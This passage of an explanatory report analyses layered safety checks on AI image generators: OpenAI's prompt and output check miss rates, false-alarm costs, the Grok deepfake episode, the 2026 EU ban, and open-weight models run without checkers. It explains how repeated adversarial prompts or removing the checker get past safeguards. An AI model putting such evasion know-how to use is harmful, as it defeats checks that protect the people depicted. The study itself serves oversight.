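| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

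In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 pictures that the picture check missed, so it was worth having even though it was the weaker of the two.

Thinking mode resembles the worked example, except that it uses training instead of steering. OpenAI trained it to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture, and it produced less than a third as many rule-breaking pictures as standard mode. Yet the share of pictures that broke the rules and would have reached users hardly changed. If the checks had still caught 96.1% of rule-breaking pictures, that share would have fallen to about 0.26%.

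The likely reason is that blatant requests are the easiest to turn into something harmless and also the easiest for the checks to recognise, so thinking mode left the checks with the harder cases. The steep fall in the prompt check's catch rate fits this explanation. OpenAI doesn't draw this conclusion, and presents thinking mode as an improvement because it produces fewer bad pictures to begin with. The two modes may also produce different kinds of picture, which could account for part of the fall.

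Both checks missed 3.9% of the rule-breaking pictures in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Shared blind spots explain little of this increase. If the checks failed independently, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the pictures in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The checks mostly failed on different pictures, but each had a harder set in thinking mode.

### The newest figures

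OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes much the same layers for the successor model. A language model checks each request against the rules, and a monitoring model examines the text and any uploaded pictures before generation and the generated image afterwards. The table shows how the system handled prompts designed to break the rules. "Sunburst" and "Flare" are the two versions of the new model.

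| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 0.52% |

None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. Images 2.0 has a rate of 1.64% here and 0.87% in its own card, so these rates depend on the prompts and the counting method and can't be read as the product's failure rate in everyday use.

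The figures for individual categories are based on very few pictures. The percentages for sexual prompts are all consistent with a set of 193, which would make 0.52% one unsafe picture and 2.07% four. The figures for extremism are consistent with a set of 39. Neither new version produced an unsafe picture in that category, but a system that failed on 7% of prompts would also produce none in about one of every 17 tests of that size.

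With a failure rate of about 1%, a determined user can still get an unsafe picture by trying repeatedly. If attempts are independent, someone using Sunburst would need about 270 adversarial prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one. However, the checks would block around 60 of those prompts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice this pattern and close the account, which it can't do when people run the model on their own computers.

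Human review appears only briefly in these documents. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, and it suspends some accounts, but it does not report how many cases the reviewers see or how many they judge correctly. Before release, a bioweapons expert judged that a few Images 2.0 pictures, made from prompts for material such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response.

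Nobody could review every picture by hand. At five seconds each, a million pictures would take one person about 1,400 hours. Reviewers can realistically look only at cases that automated checks or users have flagged, so they seldom see what the checks miss.

### The cost of false alarms

Harmless requests usually far outnumber risky ones, so a small increase in the rate of false alarms can affect many more people than the safeguard protects. For example, a service might receive a million requests, 10,000 of them risky. At the failure rates from OpenAI's real-world test in 2025, without chat refusals it would show 710 rule-breaking pictures and wrongly refuse 3,960 requests. With chat refusals, it would show 680 and wrongly refuse 6,930. Chat refusals would therefore prevent 30 rule-breaking pictures but add 2,970 wrong refusals, or 99 for each picture prevented.

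The ratio depends on the invented share of risky requests, and the underlying differences are only 0.3 percentage points each, so they may be partly noise. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented, since 99 refusals may be hard to justify if they prevent one tasteless joke but easily justified if they prevent one sexual picture of a child.

When OpenAI launched its 2025 image generator, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children, so a classifier sorted the people in uploaded pictures into adults and children. OpenAI deliberately tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier found 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, but 20% of the pictures it labelled as children, roughly 270, showed something else. It recognised only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults as adults.

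More than a quarter of the test pictures showed real-looking children. If only 10% of users' uploads did, and the error rates stayed the same, almost half of the pictures labelled as showing children would be false alarms. Adults who look young would have the most trouble editing pictures of themselves.

### Grok and the pictures of real people

In early 2026, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, let users make sexualised pictures of real people. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, mentions pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. After an international outcry, X announced new limits on Grok's image tool, and several countries restricted access to X, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

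The scale is uncertain. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) attributes millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images to Grok, including some of minors, but gives no source for the number. These press accounts also don't establish which checks Grok had before the outcry, which of them failed, how well the new limits work or what official investigations found. The episode can't be compared layer by layer with OpenAI's figures. It does show that such images can reach the public even when a company runs the model itself and could have checked every image.

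Edited photographs of real people are also harder to check than most of the concepts in this field. A picture of an adult in a bikini is abusive if someone made it from a colleague's photograph, but it may look the same as an unremarkable picture in a holiday brochure. The checker therefore needs the user's upload and request as well as the finished picture. OpenAI's 2.5 system analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to look for malicious edits.

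### The European ban

The outcry over Grok contributed to a new European Union ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibited practices to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

One rule concerns systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The second rule has an exception where national law allows such work, for example in criminal investigations or in testing whether a system complies. Under that exception, researchers might be able to test directly what Creţu and colleagues could study only through pictures of children with glasses.

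The ban doesn't cover every system that could produce such material. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service in two cases:

- The system's purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

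Deployers, people who use a system in their work, break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the material. They may use a poorly protected system for something lawful, and they don't break the ban if it produces the material by accident.

According to the regulation's introductory notes, the ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, people nobody could identify, or edits that don't expose more of the body, such as a new background. It also doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. The pictures of Busch in a bikini, which helped bring about the ban, might therefore have been legal under it. However, the notes count exposed buttocks as intimate, so the cut of the bikini could matter. SLD's evaluation applied a similar standard when it counted a picture of a woman in a bikini as a success.

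The notes list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. The list doesn't name steering, but it isn't exhaustive. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider whose checks fail on 1% of adversarial prompts can't tell from the text alone whether that is good enough. The required standard will presumably rise as the leading systems improve.

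An output checker can recognise nudity and perhaps a real person's face, but it can't enforce the whole ban, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented. A provider that wants to permit intimate pictures of consenting adults therefore needs a reliable way to collect proof of consent, which the notes call for in systems intended for intimate material. Other providers can block all realistic nudity of identifiable people, though this also means refusing some lawful requests.

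The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that violating the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. On the day it took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

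Enforcement started slowly. According to UA.News, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires. Better output checks would not stop such sites, because their purpose is to make these pictures.

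In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights group European Digital Rights (EDRi) accepts that the harms are real but argues that legislators rushed the bans and added them the wrong way, even though the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. EDRi also objects that companies can still export systems from the EU that are illegal inside it.

### Models that run without the checker

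Anyone with Stable Diffusion's published weights can generate pictures without the output checker that came with the model. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found signs of this on Lexica, the public gallery where they had collected their prompts. The site had recently added its own image generator. When they tried examples they knew the checker withheld, the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction.

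"Safe Latent Diffusion" recommends using a checker alongside SLD for sensitive uses. The advice makes sense for an operator who wants the protection, such as a school that runs the model for its pupils, because such an operator has no reason to remove the safeguards. Even together, they can't stop a user who has the model's weights and wants a forbidden picture, because that user can remove both.

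The European regulation takes some account of this. Its notes, which mention open-source releases, say that what is reasonable for correcting misuse depends on how the provider distributes the system. A developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Before release, however, the test is whether users could get the material without significant technical modification. Leaving out a separate checker may take only a small change to the program, so a provider of open weights probably can't rely on a checker alone. So the developer's work on the training data and the weights before release matters more.
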